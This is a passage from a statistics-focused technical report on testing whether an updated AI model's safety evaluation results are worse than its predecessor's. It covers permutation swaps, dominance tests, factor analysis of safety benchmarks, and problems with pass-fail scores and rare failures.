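Zhang and colleagues checked this in their simulation with 32 slices and 512 observations per slice. They used the same random numbers on every slice for none, half or all of the observations:

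| Shared randomness | Harmful model certified | Improved model certified |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.90% | 24.2% |
| 50% | 2.79% | 62.7% |
| 100% | 2.79% | 95.7% |

The improved model had a 96% chance of passing on each slice, and certification required passing on all 32. If the slices were independent, its chance of certification was about 24%. That chance stayed at 96% if the slices shared all their randomness, because they then passed or failed together.

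This protection covers dependence between metrics but not dependence between test items within a metric. If a developer treats 15 variants of the same request as independent, the p-value for that metric may be invalid, and the joint test's false positive rate can then exceed its nominal level. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping all translations of a source text in the same cluster.

### Swapping whole prompts

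For an alarm, the developer can let the data supply the correlations by randomly swapping the two models' labels:

1. Sort the prompts into units that are independent of each other. A unit may be one prompt or a whole seed family with its translations and paraphrases.
2. Compute the chosen statistic from the real data, such as the largest standardised rise on any metric.
3. Toss a fair coin for each unit. On heads, swap the two models' labels for the whole unit and on every metric at once.
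4. Recompute the statistic from the swapped data.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 B times, for example 9,999. The p-value is (1 + the number of swapped results at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1).

When a permutation test randomly swaps the two models' scores on a prompt, it must swap the scores for all metrics together. Suppose the new model scores (1, 1, 0) on a prompt and its predecessor scores (0, 0, 0), where 1 marks a failure. Swapping the full vectors turns two new failures into two improvements. If the developer tossed a separate coin for each metric, one failure could stay while the other became an improvement, and the simulation would understate how often chance makes both failure rates rise together.

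When all ten metrics are identical, the largest rise in each swapped dataset equals the rise on any one metric, so the false-alarm rate returns to about 5%. The false-alarm rates for Fisher's statistic and the pooled count also return to about 5% if the developer computes their p-values from the swapped datasets.

In the running example, the upper limit of 4.4% for the largest rise also applies to the swap. The result is therefore significant at the 5% level no matter how the disagreements overlap, as long as the 1,000 prompts are independent.

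A developer can also use swaps to check how often a test reports false differences. *Measured or Real?* (2026) reports this check on four accuracy benchmarks. For each question, the researchers randomly reassigned the models' complete scores to the model labels, so no true differences between models remained. A method with a nominal 5% level then reported at least one difference in 5.0% to 7.0% of trials, depending on the benchmark. With only 200 trials per benchmark, these rates are consistent with 5%.

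### What the swap assumes

The swap gives an exact test if the two models are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, meaning that exchanging their score vectors on any unit would leave the joint distribution of the data unchanged. Equal failure rates do not guarantee this. In the earlier example, the two models have the same failure rate on each metric, but they are not exchangeable because one model's failures never coincide and the other's always do.

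This matters less in a large sample if the statistic uses only changes in failure rates. Swapping a whole unit reverses the sign of every difference but does not change the differences' sizes or the products between them, so the swapped data have approximately the right variances and correlations. A test using a statistic that counts joint failures could still correctly reject the null hypothesis, because the models' joint behaviour does differ.

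The method also needs enough independent units. Four seed families allow only 16 ways to assign the labels, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/16, or 6.3%, no matter how many variants each family contains. The psychological-safety study described earlier had 70 conversations per model but only 14 scenarios. To draw conclusions about other scenarios, a developer should treat the study as having 14 units.

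A swap tests for no change, so it does not directly show whether a rise is within a tolerance. For a non-inferiority test, the developer can instead resample whole seed families at random with replacement, keeping both models' scores on all metrics for each family, and recalculate the changes thousands of times. The spread of the results gives an upper confidence limit for each metric. Arawjo warns against such bootstrap intervals in evaluations with fewer than 100 items, and when prompts are clustered, the items to count are the families.

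### When the test can name a metric

A significant largest rise shows that the models differ in some way, but developers usually want to make a more specific claim, such as that harmful compliance has risen. Peter Westfall and Stanley Young's permutation method gives each metric an adjusted p-value, which is the share of swaps in which the largest rise on any metric is at least as large as that metric's observed rise.

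Claiming that a particular metric has worsened requires a condition called subset pivotality. *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann, 2011) defines this to mean that the joint distribution of the p-values for any group of unchanged metrics does not depend on whether other metrics have changed. Under this condition, the chance of wrongly naming any metric as worse is at most 5%, even if others have truly worsened.

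Suppose harmful compliance has risen and the other two metrics have not changed. The developer would wrongly report either of those two as worse only if its measured rise exceeded the cut-off for the largest of all three rises. That cut-off is at least as high as the one for the larger of the two unchanged metrics' rises, which chance alone exceeds at most 5% of the time, so the developer makes this error at most 5% of the time.

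The condition is plausible when the developer calculates each metric's statistic only from that metric's scores and the two models are exchangeable on the unchanged metrics. It can fail if the privacy statistic also uses harmful-compliance results. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) applies this kind of maximum test to language-model failures but makes no general claim about single hypotheses, because the necessary conditions may not hold in every audit.

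If the conditions hold in the running example, the developer can name harmful compliance as the metric that has worsened. A permuted pooled count or Fisher statistic does not support a claim about a specific metric, because it gives only one p-value for all the metrics together.

### Effective tests and negative weights

Another approach is to estimate the correlations and use them to adjust the significance threshold. One version replaces the number of metrics in the Bonferroni correction with a smaller "effective" number of tests. If ten metrics form two unrelated groups and the metrics within each group are identical, there are effectively two tests, and each p-value can be compared with about 2.5% instead of 0.5%.

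When metrics are partly correlated, no single effective number of tests gives the correct cut-off at every significance level. For ten metrics with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the correct cut-off corresponds to about seven tests at the 5% level and about eight at the 1% level.

Swapping the old and new models' labels at random finds the cut-off without estimating the correlations between metrics. Meinshausen and colleagues prove that this Westfall-Young cut-off approaches the best possible single cut-off as the number of tests grows, provided that few metrics have changed and correlations stay within small groups of metrics. A safety evaluation with ten metrics has too few tests for the proof to guarantee this, so the result is only a guide.

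O'Brien's generalised least squares test, whose weights can turn negative, also relies on estimated correlations. *Efficiency of multivariate tests in trials in progressive supranuclear palsy* explains that the weights are the row sums of the inverse correlation matrix. With two metrics the weights are equal. With three, if one metric has a correlation of r with each of two others, and those two have a correlation of s with each other, the first metric's weight is negative whenever

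r > (1 + s)/2.

This could easily happen if a developer tests an overall harmfulness score alongside two specific kinds of harm. With the correlations from the earlier example, r = 0.7 and s = 0.2, the weights are about −0.91, 1.36 and 1.36. The test can then reward a regression:

| Standardised rises | Generalised least squares | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1.5, 1.5 | 3.03 | 0.001 |
| 3, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.01 | 0.16 |

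The second model is worse on the overall score and no better on the other two, yet only the first model triggers the alarm. The formula assumes that every metric has the same true standardised change. If so, a large rise on the first metric suggests that shared noise has also raised the others, so the test subtracts that noise. This reasoning fails if the first metric has truly worsened more than the others.

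O'Brien's ordinary sum test gives a statistic of 2.41 for the second model (p = 0.008). The supranuclear palsy paper also cites simulations in which the generalised least squares test produced far too many false alarms in small samples. Computing that test's p-value by permutation would correct the false-alarm rate, but the weights would stay negative. *A CV-TMLE global test approach to improve power* points out that permutation alone does not determine how to combine the outcomes.

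### One safety factor or several

Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden traits that could explain why scores are correlated across models. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 61 model configurations, using 3,150 harmful prompts from the MultiJail benchmark. The prompts covered ten languages and 18 categories of harm, and each configuration answered every prompt ten times.

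One factor accounted for 7.37 times as much variation as the next largest (measured by eigenvalue), well above the ratio of 3 that the researchers required. They conclude that models refuse different kinds of harmful request mainly through a shared mechanism. On a second benchmark, XSafety, the ratio was only 3.31, which they call borderline.

The 61 configurations came from 16 base models, most run at several randomness settings, so they were far from independent. All the prompts were harmful requests, on which a refusal counts as safe. A general tendency to refuse would produce a single factor in such data even if the models differed greatly in honesty or needless refusals.

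*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result for a broader set of metrics, covering eight benchmarks and 134 models. One factor explained 47% of the variance. Three factors, which the paper names refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Truthfulness and refusal strictness were almost uncorrelated (0.01).

Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two of the benchmarks for harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both correlated negatively with a test of needless refusals (between −0.67 and −0.77), so models that complied less with harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones.

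For agents, even three factors may be too many. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found a median correlation of 0.22 between agent-safety benchmarks, and its test for the number of factors retained none. Two benchmarks appeared to trade off across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models. About a quarter of random groups of seven from those 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. A developer that estimates correlations from its last few releases could easily see one this strong by chance.

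These figures describe how scores vary from model to model, so none of them belongs in a formula for the false-alarm rate, which depends on how chance differences between two particular models vary from prompt to prompt. If HarmBench and SORRY-Bench have unrelated prompts, their correlation of 0.89 does not by itself make Fisher's test liberal. But it suggests that a real change on one will often come with a change on the other, which favours a test that adds up the rises across metrics.

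### Whether to merge redundant metrics

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that an unweighted average gives extra weight to any behaviour that several similar benchmarks measure. Near-duplicate metrics also make the Bonferroni correction stricter without adding much information. Merging them would leave fewer tests, and the larger combined sample could make smaller changes detectable. Merging could also save money. The researchers recovered their three factors with tests of 25 prompts each, which together made up less than 2% of the full set.

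However, metrics that moved together in past models may diverge in the next one. An update may change how a model handles private data without changing its answers about weapons. Even in the MultiJail data, where one factor dominates, models differed considerably in which categories of harm they handled worst. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that benchmarks ranked models similarly on fraud and adult content, but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate.

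Safety metrics that share a label are not necessarily correlated either. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares benchmarks meant to measure the same concept. Capability benchmarks ranked models consistently, but safety benchmarks did not. The inconsistency may arise because concepts such as harmlessness have several parts, not because the benchmarks are bad.

Merging metrics also weakens a tolerance, because if a developer allows the average of two failure rates to rise by one point, one rate can rise by two points while the other stays the same. Averaging harmful compliance with needless refusals is worse, because the two are strongly negatively correlated and the average would often hide a trade-off.

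Merging metrics has little statistical benefit if the developer uses whole-prompt swaps, which already avoid the penalty for duplicates. In an intersection-union test, metrics with redundant results pass or fail together, so keeping them separate loses little power. Merging makes most sense for reworded versions of the same test that share a judge and a tolerance. The developer should decide whether to merge before seeing the new model's results, and should still publish the separate failure rates.

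## Testing whether one model's whole score distribution is worse

Tests on failure rates and averages can miss a change in the worst outputs. In the earlier severity example, new model A has a lower average score than its predecessor but three times as many outputs with the worst score. A dominance test can in principle detect this because it compares whole distributions. Exact dominance rarely holds in practice, so researchers test a relaxed version.

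### Why exact dominance is too strict

*Tests for almost stochastic dominance* (Baíllo, Cárcamo and Mora-Corral, 2024) explains that a sample cannot prove that one distribution dominates another. Close to almost any pair of distributions in which one dominates, there is another pair in which neither does, and the two pairs cannot be told apart from a sample. Suppose a new model is safer than its predecessor, except that one output in ten million scores higher than anything the predecessor produces. Dominance then fails, but the results of a test on 1,000 prompts would almost certainly look the same as if it held.

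Many tests therefore make dominance the null hypothesis and look for evidence against it, which has the same weakness as the no-detected-harm rule.

Exact dominance is even rarer with several metrics. *Almost stochastic dominance via optimal transport* (Müller and Wiesel, 2026) notes that one multivariate normal distribution can dominate another only if their covariance matrices are identical. If scores followed such distributions, an update that slightly changed the correlation between two metrics would rule out dominance, whatever happened to the averages. In one of the paper's examples, an earlier algorithm had reported dominance because it ignored probabilities below one in a million.

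### The violation ratio

Almost stochastic dominance, which Leshno and Levy introduced in 2002, allows a small violation. Take the claim that the new model is safer, and let Q_X and Q_Y be the quantile functions of the new model's and the predecessor's scores. The claim holds exactly if Q_X(u) ≤ Q_Y(u) for every u. If it does not, the developer can measure two areas between the curves:

W = ∫ max(Q_X(u) − Q_Y(u), 0) du

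I = ∫ max(Q_Y(u) − Q_X(u), 0) du

W is the worsening and I the improvement. The violation ratio is

W / (W + I).

In the exact sense, the ratio is 0 if the new model is safer and 1 if it is worse. Since I − W is the fall in the average score, the ratio is below one half exactly when the new model has the lower average. The ratio for the claim that the new model is worse is one minus this ratio.

Nitsure and colleagues use a version that squares the differences before adding them:

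∫ max(Q_X(u) − Q_Y(u), 0)² du / ∫ (Q_X(u) − Q_Y(u))² du.

For new model A, the calculation needs only five groups of outputs, sorted from the least to the most severe:

| Position in the distribution | Predecessor's score | New model A's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% to 88% | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| 88% to 97% | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 97% to 99% | 3 | 10 | +7 |
| Highest 1% | 10 | 10 | 0 |

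The worsening is 0.02 × 7 = 0.14 and the improvement is 0.18 × 3 = 0.54, so the violation ratio is 0.14/0.68, or 0.21. With squared differences it is 0.98/2.60, or 0.38, because squaring gives more weight to the seven-point jump. At a threshold of 0.25, model A counts as almost safer with unsquared differences but not with squared ones.

Relaxing dominance also loses one of its advantages, because the ratio depends on the grades' numerical values and not only on their order. If the worst grade on the judge's scale had been 5 instead of 10, the squared ratio would have been 0.05.

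The version without squares is easier to interpret. Müller and Wiesel prove that W/I corresponds to a limit on how unevenly harm may rise along the scale. For model A, W/I is 0.26, so A has lower expected harm as long as one extra point of severity never counts more than about 3.9 times as much in one part of the scale as in another. A developer who thinks each point between 3 and 10 matters five times as much as each point between 0 and 3 should not call A safer.

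### Merging the metrics into one score

Nitsure and colleagues apply these ratios to several metrics by first merging them into a "portfolio" score for each output. For metric j, let G_j(x_j) be the share of all outputs, pooled across the models, that score at least as badly as x_j. With weights λ_j that add up to 1, the merged score is

H = 1 − G₁(x₁)^λ₁ × G₂(x₂)^λ₂ × … × G_m(x_m)^λ_m.

An output that is unusually bad on several metrics has a score close to 1. Using ranks puts metrics with different scales on a common footing. The developer then computes the violation ratio for H and estimates its standard error with a bootstrap, for which Nitsure and colleagues used 1,000 resamples. The null hypothesis is that the new model is not almost safer. At the 5% level, the developer rejects it if

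estimated ratio + 1.645 × standard error ≤ threshold.

For second-order dominance, the test replaces each quantile with the total score of the worst share p of outputs, for every p between 0 and 1. Exact second-order dominance is sensitive to the worst outputs, but the relaxed version can be insensitive to them. For model A the second-order violation ratio is only 0.02, so A would count as almost safer even at 0.08, the strictest threshold that Nitsure and colleagues tried. The tripling of the worst outputs has little effect on the ratio because, for any share above 30%, the totals differ by exactly the difference in averages, and those shares make up 70% of the range of integration.

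Merging the metrics also determines how much worse two failures in one output count than one. In the earlier two-metric example, the predecessor fails each metric alone on 10% of outputs, and the new model fails both on 10%. With equal weights, a single failure gets H = 0.68 and a double failure gets 0.90, so a double failure counts as only 1.3 times as bad. The squared violation ratio for the claim that the new model is safer is 0.09. A developer could therefore conclude that the new model is almost safer, although neither metric's failure rate has changed. Someone who thinks the combination is especially dangerous would disagree.

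The ranks add a second hidden weighting, because rarer failures count for more even if they are no more harmful. With two equally weighted metrics, an output that fails on only one gets a combined score of 0.97 if that failure occurs in 0.1% of outputs, but 0.68 if it occurs in 10%. The ranks also depend on which models are in the pool, so adding a third model can change the comparison between the other two.

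Nitsure and colleagues acknowledge that this score ignores the dependence between metrics. They also tried a score based on how many pooled outputs are worse on every metric. This second score agreed better with ChatGPT's judgements but needed more data to give stable rankings. With 5,000 outputs per model, it took about an hour and a half to compute, while the simpler score took less than a second.

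Their safety experiment compared five open models: three sizes of Llama 2, MosaicML's MPT 30B and Falcon 40B. Each model wrote ten completions for each of about 20,000 prompts, half of them toxic, and an automatic service scored the text on six kinds of toxicity. First- and second-order tests gave the same ranking, with MPT the least toxic and the largest Llama the most toxic. When the service scored each completion together with its prompt, Falcon moved from fourth place to second. The three Llamas differ in size and are not successive versions, so the experiment does not show how the test behaves when a model is updated.

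### Comparing whole score vectors

Rioux and colleagues avoid merging the metrics by working with couplings, the pairings of the two models' outputs that define the multivariate order. Finding the best coupling is an optimal transport problem, which means matching two distributions with the smallest total penalty across the pairs.

The cost charges only for violations. If the new model's output has scores x and its partner has scores y, the pair costs

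h(x₁ − y₁) + h(x₂ − y₂) + … + h(x_m − y_m),

where h is zero unless its argument is positive. The lowest possible average cost is zero exactly when the new model is safer in the exact sense.

The error in estimating this cost generally shrinks like n^(−1/m) for n outputs and m metrics, so halving it with nine metrics takes 2⁹, or 512, times as many outputs. Rioux and colleagues therefore add a penalty, called entropic regularisation, that grows as the coupling moves away from random pairing. For a fixed penalty, the error shrinks like 1/√n, so halving it takes only four times as many. The penalty also allows the Sinkhorn algorithm to find the coupling quickly.

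The final statistic is again a ratio:

violation ratio = cost of worsening / cost of change in either direction.

The denominator comes from a second transport problem with the cost h(z) + h(−z) on each metric. Rioux and colleagues prove that the error of the estimated ratio is approximately normal in large samples under these conditions:

- The outputs are independent draws, and the two models' samples are independent of each other.
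- The scores have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, as any bounded score does.
- The function h is smooth. With nine metrics it needs five continuous derivatives, and its slope must be bounded.
- The denominator is positive.

If the limiting variance is also positive, the bootstrap gives valid standard errors. The theorem applies to the ratio with the penalty included, not to the exact violation ratio.

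To rank several models, the researchers test every ordered pair and apply a Bonferroni correction. Twelve models give 132 pairs, so each test has a significance level of about 0.04%. They then combine the results into one ranking with a Borda count, which gives each model points for its pairwise wins. A developer comparing one new model with its predecessor would run only two tests, each at 2.5%.

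Anyone implementing the method should check the standard error, because the printed algorithm appears to divide the spread of the bootstrapped ratios by √n, although that spread already measures the error of a ratio based on n outputs. With 5,000 outputs, the extra division would make the margin of error about 70 times too small.

The language-model experiment compared 12 models on nine automatic metrics of answer quality, using between 100 and 5,000 outputs per model. The method's ranking matched a ranking based on ChatGPT's scores more closely than the rankings from either kind of merged score did. Rioux and colleagues suggest that this is because the method captures dependence between metrics. But agreement with ChatGPT is little evidence of how often the test wrongly rejects, and none of the comparisons was between successive versions of one model.

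### How smoothing changes the result

The obvious choice for h, the squared violation, is not smooth enough for the theorem. In the language-model experiment, Rioux and colleagues used a logistic cost instead:

h(z) = log(1 + e^(βz)), with β = 0.2.

This cost is above zero even when there is no violation. A pair with equal scores costs log 2 in the numerator and twice that in the denominator, which pulls the ratio towards one half. For new model A, without the entropic penalty, the effect is large:

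| Cost | Violation ratio for "A is safer" |
|---|---|
| Logistic, β = 0.2 | 0.47 |
| Logistic, β = 10 | 0.25 |
| Exact area, no smoothing | 0.21 |

If every metric runs from 0 to 1, the ratio with β = 0.2 cannot fall below about 0.43, even if every output of the predecessor fails every metric and every output of the new model passes. So no new model could pass the test at a threshold of 0.4. A developer has to choose the threshold and β together to suit the metrics' scale, and should do so before seeing the results.

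When only two models are compared using the logistic cost, the model with the lower total average score always has the lower ratio. This is because h(z) − h(−z) = βz, so the cost of calling the new model safer and the cost of calling it worse differ by exactly β times the sum of the changes in the average scores. Dependence between the metrics affects how far apart the two ratios are, but not which is lower.

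This matters for the "relative" tests that both groups propose to avoid choosing a threshold. These tests compare each model's average violation ratio against all the others. Nitsure and colleagues note that with only two models, their relative test is the same as using a threshold of 0.5. When the logistic cost is used to test an update, the relative test therefore checks only whether the unweighted sum of the averages has fallen, which a much simpler test could establish.

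### Which claim the developer has to prove

The null hypothesis in both methods is that one model does not almost dominate the other, so the consequence of an inconclusive test depends on which claim the developer tests. An inconclusive result keeps the old model in service if the claim is that the new model is safer, but allows the new model's release if the claim is that it is worse. Baíllo and colleagues set out tests in both directions, including one whose null hypothesis is that almost dominance holds.

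Testing for "almost safer" is also stricter than a non-inferiority test. A new model exactly as safe as its predecessor has not improved, so it does not count as almost safer, however much data the developer collects. A violation ratio threshold does not fix this, because it limits the worsening relative to the improvement, not the absolute amount of worsening.

One remedy is to subtract a tolerance from each of the new model's scores before computing the ratio. With a tolerance of 0.1 points on the severity scale, a new model identical to its predecessor would be 0.1 points better at every quantile and have a violation ratio of 0. The developer would need to justify the tolerance, and the published experiments on these methods do not test this variation.

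### When the two models are nearly identical

Successive versions of a model may differ very little, and the violation ratio then divides one small number by another. A change with the same shape as model A's but a hundredth of the size would have the same ratio, 0.21, because the ratio measures how consistent a change is, not its size.

Sampling noise can then decide the result. Suppose two models both have the predecessor's true severity distribution, and a developer draws 1,000 independent outputs from each. In about 60% of such comparisons, one model would appear to dominate the other exactly, giving a ratio of 0 or 1. The bootstrap spread would usually be wide enough to give some protection against a false conclusion, but the normal approximation behind the test no longer holds.

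Baíllo and colleagues show that no single bounded index can avoid this jump. Suppose a series of new models gets ever closer to the predecessor, but each is still safer at every quantile. Every model in the series gets the index's most favourable value, yet the limit of the series is a model identical to the predecessor, for which the index should favour neither model. They therefore recommend two numbers, the difference in averages and the distance between the distributions. For model A these are 0.40 and 0.68 points. A model with the same ratio but a hundredth of the change would have 0.004 and 0.0068, which would show a developer that little had changed.

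The ordinary bootstrap can also fail when the models differ, because it requires that their distribution curves not coincide over any range of scores. An update that reduces mild failures but leaves the share of outputs scored 10 unchanged would break this condition. Baíllo and colleagues give a modified bootstrap for such cases, which requires the developer to choose another setting.

Müller and Wiesel give a bound that shows how quickly W/I becomes unstable as the average improvement shrinks. Model A's W/I is 0.26, and its average improvement is 0.40 points. If its outputs moved by 0.04 points on average, W/I could rise to at most 0.33. If the average improvement had been only 0.05 points, the limit for the same movement would be 0.85.

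Smoothing removes the numerical problem because the logistic cost keeps the denominator well above zero. But nearly identical models then have a ratio close to one half, so the developer can't certify the new model at any threshold clearly below that.

### Relaxations that stay consistent

The squared ratio has a further flaw for a series of updates. Müller and Wiesel point out that with a fixed threshold it need not be transitive. In this invented example, each version gives one third of its outputs each of the scores shown:

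| | Lowest third | Middle third | Highest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Version 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Version 3 | 0 | 4 | 9 |

Version 2 is almost safer than version 1, and version 3 is almost safer than version 2, each with a squared ratio of 1/5. But from version 1 to version 3 the ratio is 1/3. At a threshold of 0.25, a developer would approve both updates but reject replacing version 1 directly with version 3. The two one-point rises among the worst outputs add up to a two-point rise, and squaring makes that count four times as much as a one-point rise.

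Their alternative extends W/I to several metrics. It divides the smallest possible worsening by the sum of that worsening and the fall in the total average score. This version is always transitive and requires solving one transport problem instead of two. Light independently reached an equivalent measure, the limit on worsening described earlier, and adds a guarantee for finite samples. The guarantee doesn't rely on a normal approximation, but it requires more data. On a severity scale from 0 to 10, certifying model A with a limit of 0.5 would take about 22,000 outputs from each model, if the shares in the samples matched the true shares.

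Light's second relaxation uses conditional value at risk, another name for the tail average. The developer lists the kinds of bad output that matter and gives each a reference weight. The new model counts as safer if the weighted probability of bad outputs does not rise under any weights within fixed multiples of the reference weights. To check this, the developer sorts the kinds of bad output by how much their probabilities rose and puts as much weight as allowed on those that rose most.

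For model A, scores above 0 became 18 percentage points less common, and scores of 10 became 2 percentage points more common. If each of these two events has a reference weight of 50%, and its weight can range from half to twice that, the weights least favourable to A are 25% on scores above 0 and 75% on scores of 10. With those weights, the weighted probability still falls by 3 percentage points. A is safer by this standard unless scores of 10 can receive more than 90% of the weight.

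Here the guarantee needs about 4,000 outputs from each model, again if the samples match the true shares. A change a tenth as large would need about 400,000. With this relaxation, the developer has to state the value judgement openly by writing down which events count and how much. Neither paper tests it on language models. Light used the data from online sellers described earlier. Müller and Wiesel compared sunshine intensity in two cities, and also compared two normal distributions.

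### Using paired prompts

The tests of Nitsure, Rioux and Light all treat the two models' outputs as independent samples. In the experiments on answer quality, every model responded to the same instructions, but Rioux and colleagues' algorithm resamples each model's outputs separately. As with failure rates, ignoring the pairing usually overstates the noise and makes the test less sensitive. Baíllo and colleagues expect their large-sample results to extend to matched pairs if the dependence is not too strong. A developer can resample whole prompts, keeping both models' outputs for each prompt together, as for a non-inferiority test.

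Even then, the ratio compares two overall distributions and not the answers to individual prompts. Belzunce and Martínez-Riquelme (2023), in *A new stochastic dominance criterion for dependent random variables with applications*, build the pairing into the order itself. Let D be the new model's score on a prompt minus the predecessor's. For continuous scores, the new model is no worse in their sense if

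P(D > t) ≤ P(−D > t) for every t ≥ 0.

Worsenings larger than t must be no more common than improvements larger than t, for every size of change t. The test statistic is √n times the largest observed excess of worsenings over improvements at any t. A simulation then estimates how often chance would produce a value that high.

Suppose a new model is three points better on 60 of 1,000 prompts, seven points worse on 20 and unchanged on the rest. It is slightly better on average. But it is worse by more than three points on 2% of prompts and better by more than three points on none, so the statistic is 0.63 and the p-value is about 0.01. The test therefore detects an increase in large declines that the average would hide.

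The null hypothesis is that the new model is no worse, so this test works as an alarm and cannot certify a release. It also gives too many false alarms when the models are almost equally good. In one simulation by Belzunce and Martínez-Riquelme, the scores were normal and the average for what would be the new model was 0.01 lower, so the null hypothesis was true. At a nominal 5% level, the rates of false rejection were:

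| Pairs | New test | Paired t-test |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 4.6% |
| 100 | 45% | 4.0% |
| 200 | 29% | 3.0% |
| 500 | 8% | 2.1% |

Belzunce and Martínez-Riquelme emphasise that the false-alarm rate falls as the sample grows. But model updates often make only a tiny difference, and a test that raises a false alarm 29% of the time with 200 prompts is far too liberal. A developer could keep the statistic but get its p-value from the label swap described earlier, which keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5% if the models are exchangeable.

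The order is not always transitive. Because it compares the sizes of differences, it also depends on the numerical spacing of the grades. Belzunce and Martínez-Riquelme applied the test to weekly returns on technology shares, not to AI models. The test handles one metric at a time, and they leave the properties and statistics of a version for several metrics to future work.

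## Why pass-fail scores can invalidate a test

Most safety metrics record only a pass or a fail, and failures are usually rare. Many of the tests described so far use formulas meant for continuous scores. With pass-fail scores, some of these tests reject too often and others not often enough.

### Attainable p-values

The exact McNemar test treats each discordant prompt as the toss of a fair coin. With four discordant prompts, the lowest possible p-value is (1/2)⁴, or 0.0625, which occurs when all four count against the new model. A developer testing at the 5% level therefore cannot reject the null hypothesis, however unsafe the new model is. Five discordant prompts are enough if all five count against the new model (p = 0.031). A Bonferroni correction for ten metrics lowers the threshold to 0.005, which requires at least eight discordant prompts, because the lowest possible p-value with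 seven is 0.0078.

With five discordant prompts, the only attainable p-values are 0.031, 0.19, 0.50, 0.81, 0.97 and 1. A developer who sets the level at 5% is in effect testing at 3.1%, because the next value up is 0.19. Exact tests on counts are conservative because their real rate of false rejection is the highest attainable p-value that does not exceed the level.

The table gives this rate for the exact test and for the usual normal approximation, which rejects if (b − c)/√(b + c) is above 1.645:

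| Discordant prompts | Exact test | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 0% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 6.3% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 5.5% |
| 12 | 1.9% | 7.3% |
| 28 | 4.4% | 4.4% |

The normal approximation can produce too many false alarms or too few. If there are three discordant prompts and all count against the new model, the statistic is 1.73 and the developer raises an alarm, although this result would occur by chance one time in eight if each discordant prompt were equally likely to count against either model. With six discordant prompts, the approximation is as conservative as the exact test.

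Rare failures make the problem worse. Suppose a developer tests two equally safe models on 1,000 prompts, and they disagree on 0.3% of prompts on average. About 82% of such evaluations have four or fewer discordant prompts, which is too few for the exact test to reject. Its overall false-alarm rate is about 0.4%. If the new model alone instead fails on 0.5% of prompts and the predecessor alone on 0.1%, the exact test detects the rise only about 31% of the time. Using such a conservative test as an alarm therefore biases the developer towards release.

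### Small evaluations and zero failures

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) examine the same problem in confidence intervals in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. The CLT is the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent scores is approximately normal. They simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions, drew each model's true success rate uniformly between 0 and 1, and counted how often the interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals based on the CLT contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%.

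That average understates the problem for safety metrics, because their failure rates are close to zero. If the true rate is 1% and the developer tests 100 prompts, the normal interval misses it about 37% of the time. Nearly all of those misses happen when the sample has no failures, which makes the estimated standard error zero and shrinks the interval to a single point at zero.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson's interval, a formula for proportions, or a Bayesian interval that initially assumes every failure rate is equally likely. For two models tested on the same questions, they recommend a Bayesian calculation that allows for correlation between the models' answers. They say a simpler Bayesian calculation that ignores the pairing is a reasonable alternative. In their simulations of paired comparisons, every non-Bayesian method did badly in small samples. They accept the normal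 approximation for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but deliberately don't give an exact cut-off.

Their coverage figures are averages over the success rates they drew, so they do not guarantee coverage at every rate. After 100 prompts without a failure, the two-sided 95% Bayesian interval for the failure rate runs from 0.025% to 3.6%, so it misses any true rate below 0.025%. This does little harm in a safety evaluation, where the upper limit matters most.

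A developer can work out that upper limit directly. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failure on N independent prompts is (1 − r)^N. This chance drops to 5% when

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N.

After 1,000 prompts without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3% on prompts of that kind. If the new model passes every prompt its predecessor passed, the same limit applies to any increase in the failure rate. To show that any increase is below 0.1 percentage points, the developer needs about 3,000 prompts with no new failures.

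The normal approximation is especially dangerous in a non-inferiority test. When both models get the same result on every prompt, the estimated change and its standard error are both zero, so the new model passes with any tolerance and any number of prompts. Suppose the tolerance is one point, the new model fails on an extra 2% of prompts, and the developer tests only 50. About 36% of such evaluations contain no new failure, and the developer would certify the model each time. The exact limit for 50 prompts without a new failure is 5.8 points, which is above the tolerance, so the model should not be certified.

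### Fisher's method with discrete p-values

When nothing has changed, a metric with a continuous p-value contributes 2 on average to the total in Fisher's method, but a pass-fail metric with four discordant prompts contributes only 1.24. The total for ten such independent pass-fail metrics therefore averages 12.4 instead of 20, but the developer still compares it with the usual cut-off of 31.4. As a result, the false-alarm rate is about 0.02% instead of the nominal 5%.

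Kübler and colleagues saw a mild version of this effect in their simulations, where Fisher's method became slightly conservative as the number of benchmarks grew. Their simulated benchmarks usually had 50 or more discordant questions each, but safety metrics can have far fewer.

One remedy is the mid-p-value, which counts only half the probability of the observed result:

mid-p = P(K > b) + ½ P(K = b).

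With four discordant prompts that all count against the new model, the mid-p-value is 0.031 instead of 0.0625. Rubin-Delanchy, Heard and Lawson (2015), in *Meta-analysis of mid-p-values*, give limits on how often chance would produce a given combination of independent mid-p-values. If F is Fisher's statistic computed from n mid-p-values, and t is at least 2n, then

P(F ≥ t) ≤ exp(n − t/2 − n ln(2n/t)).

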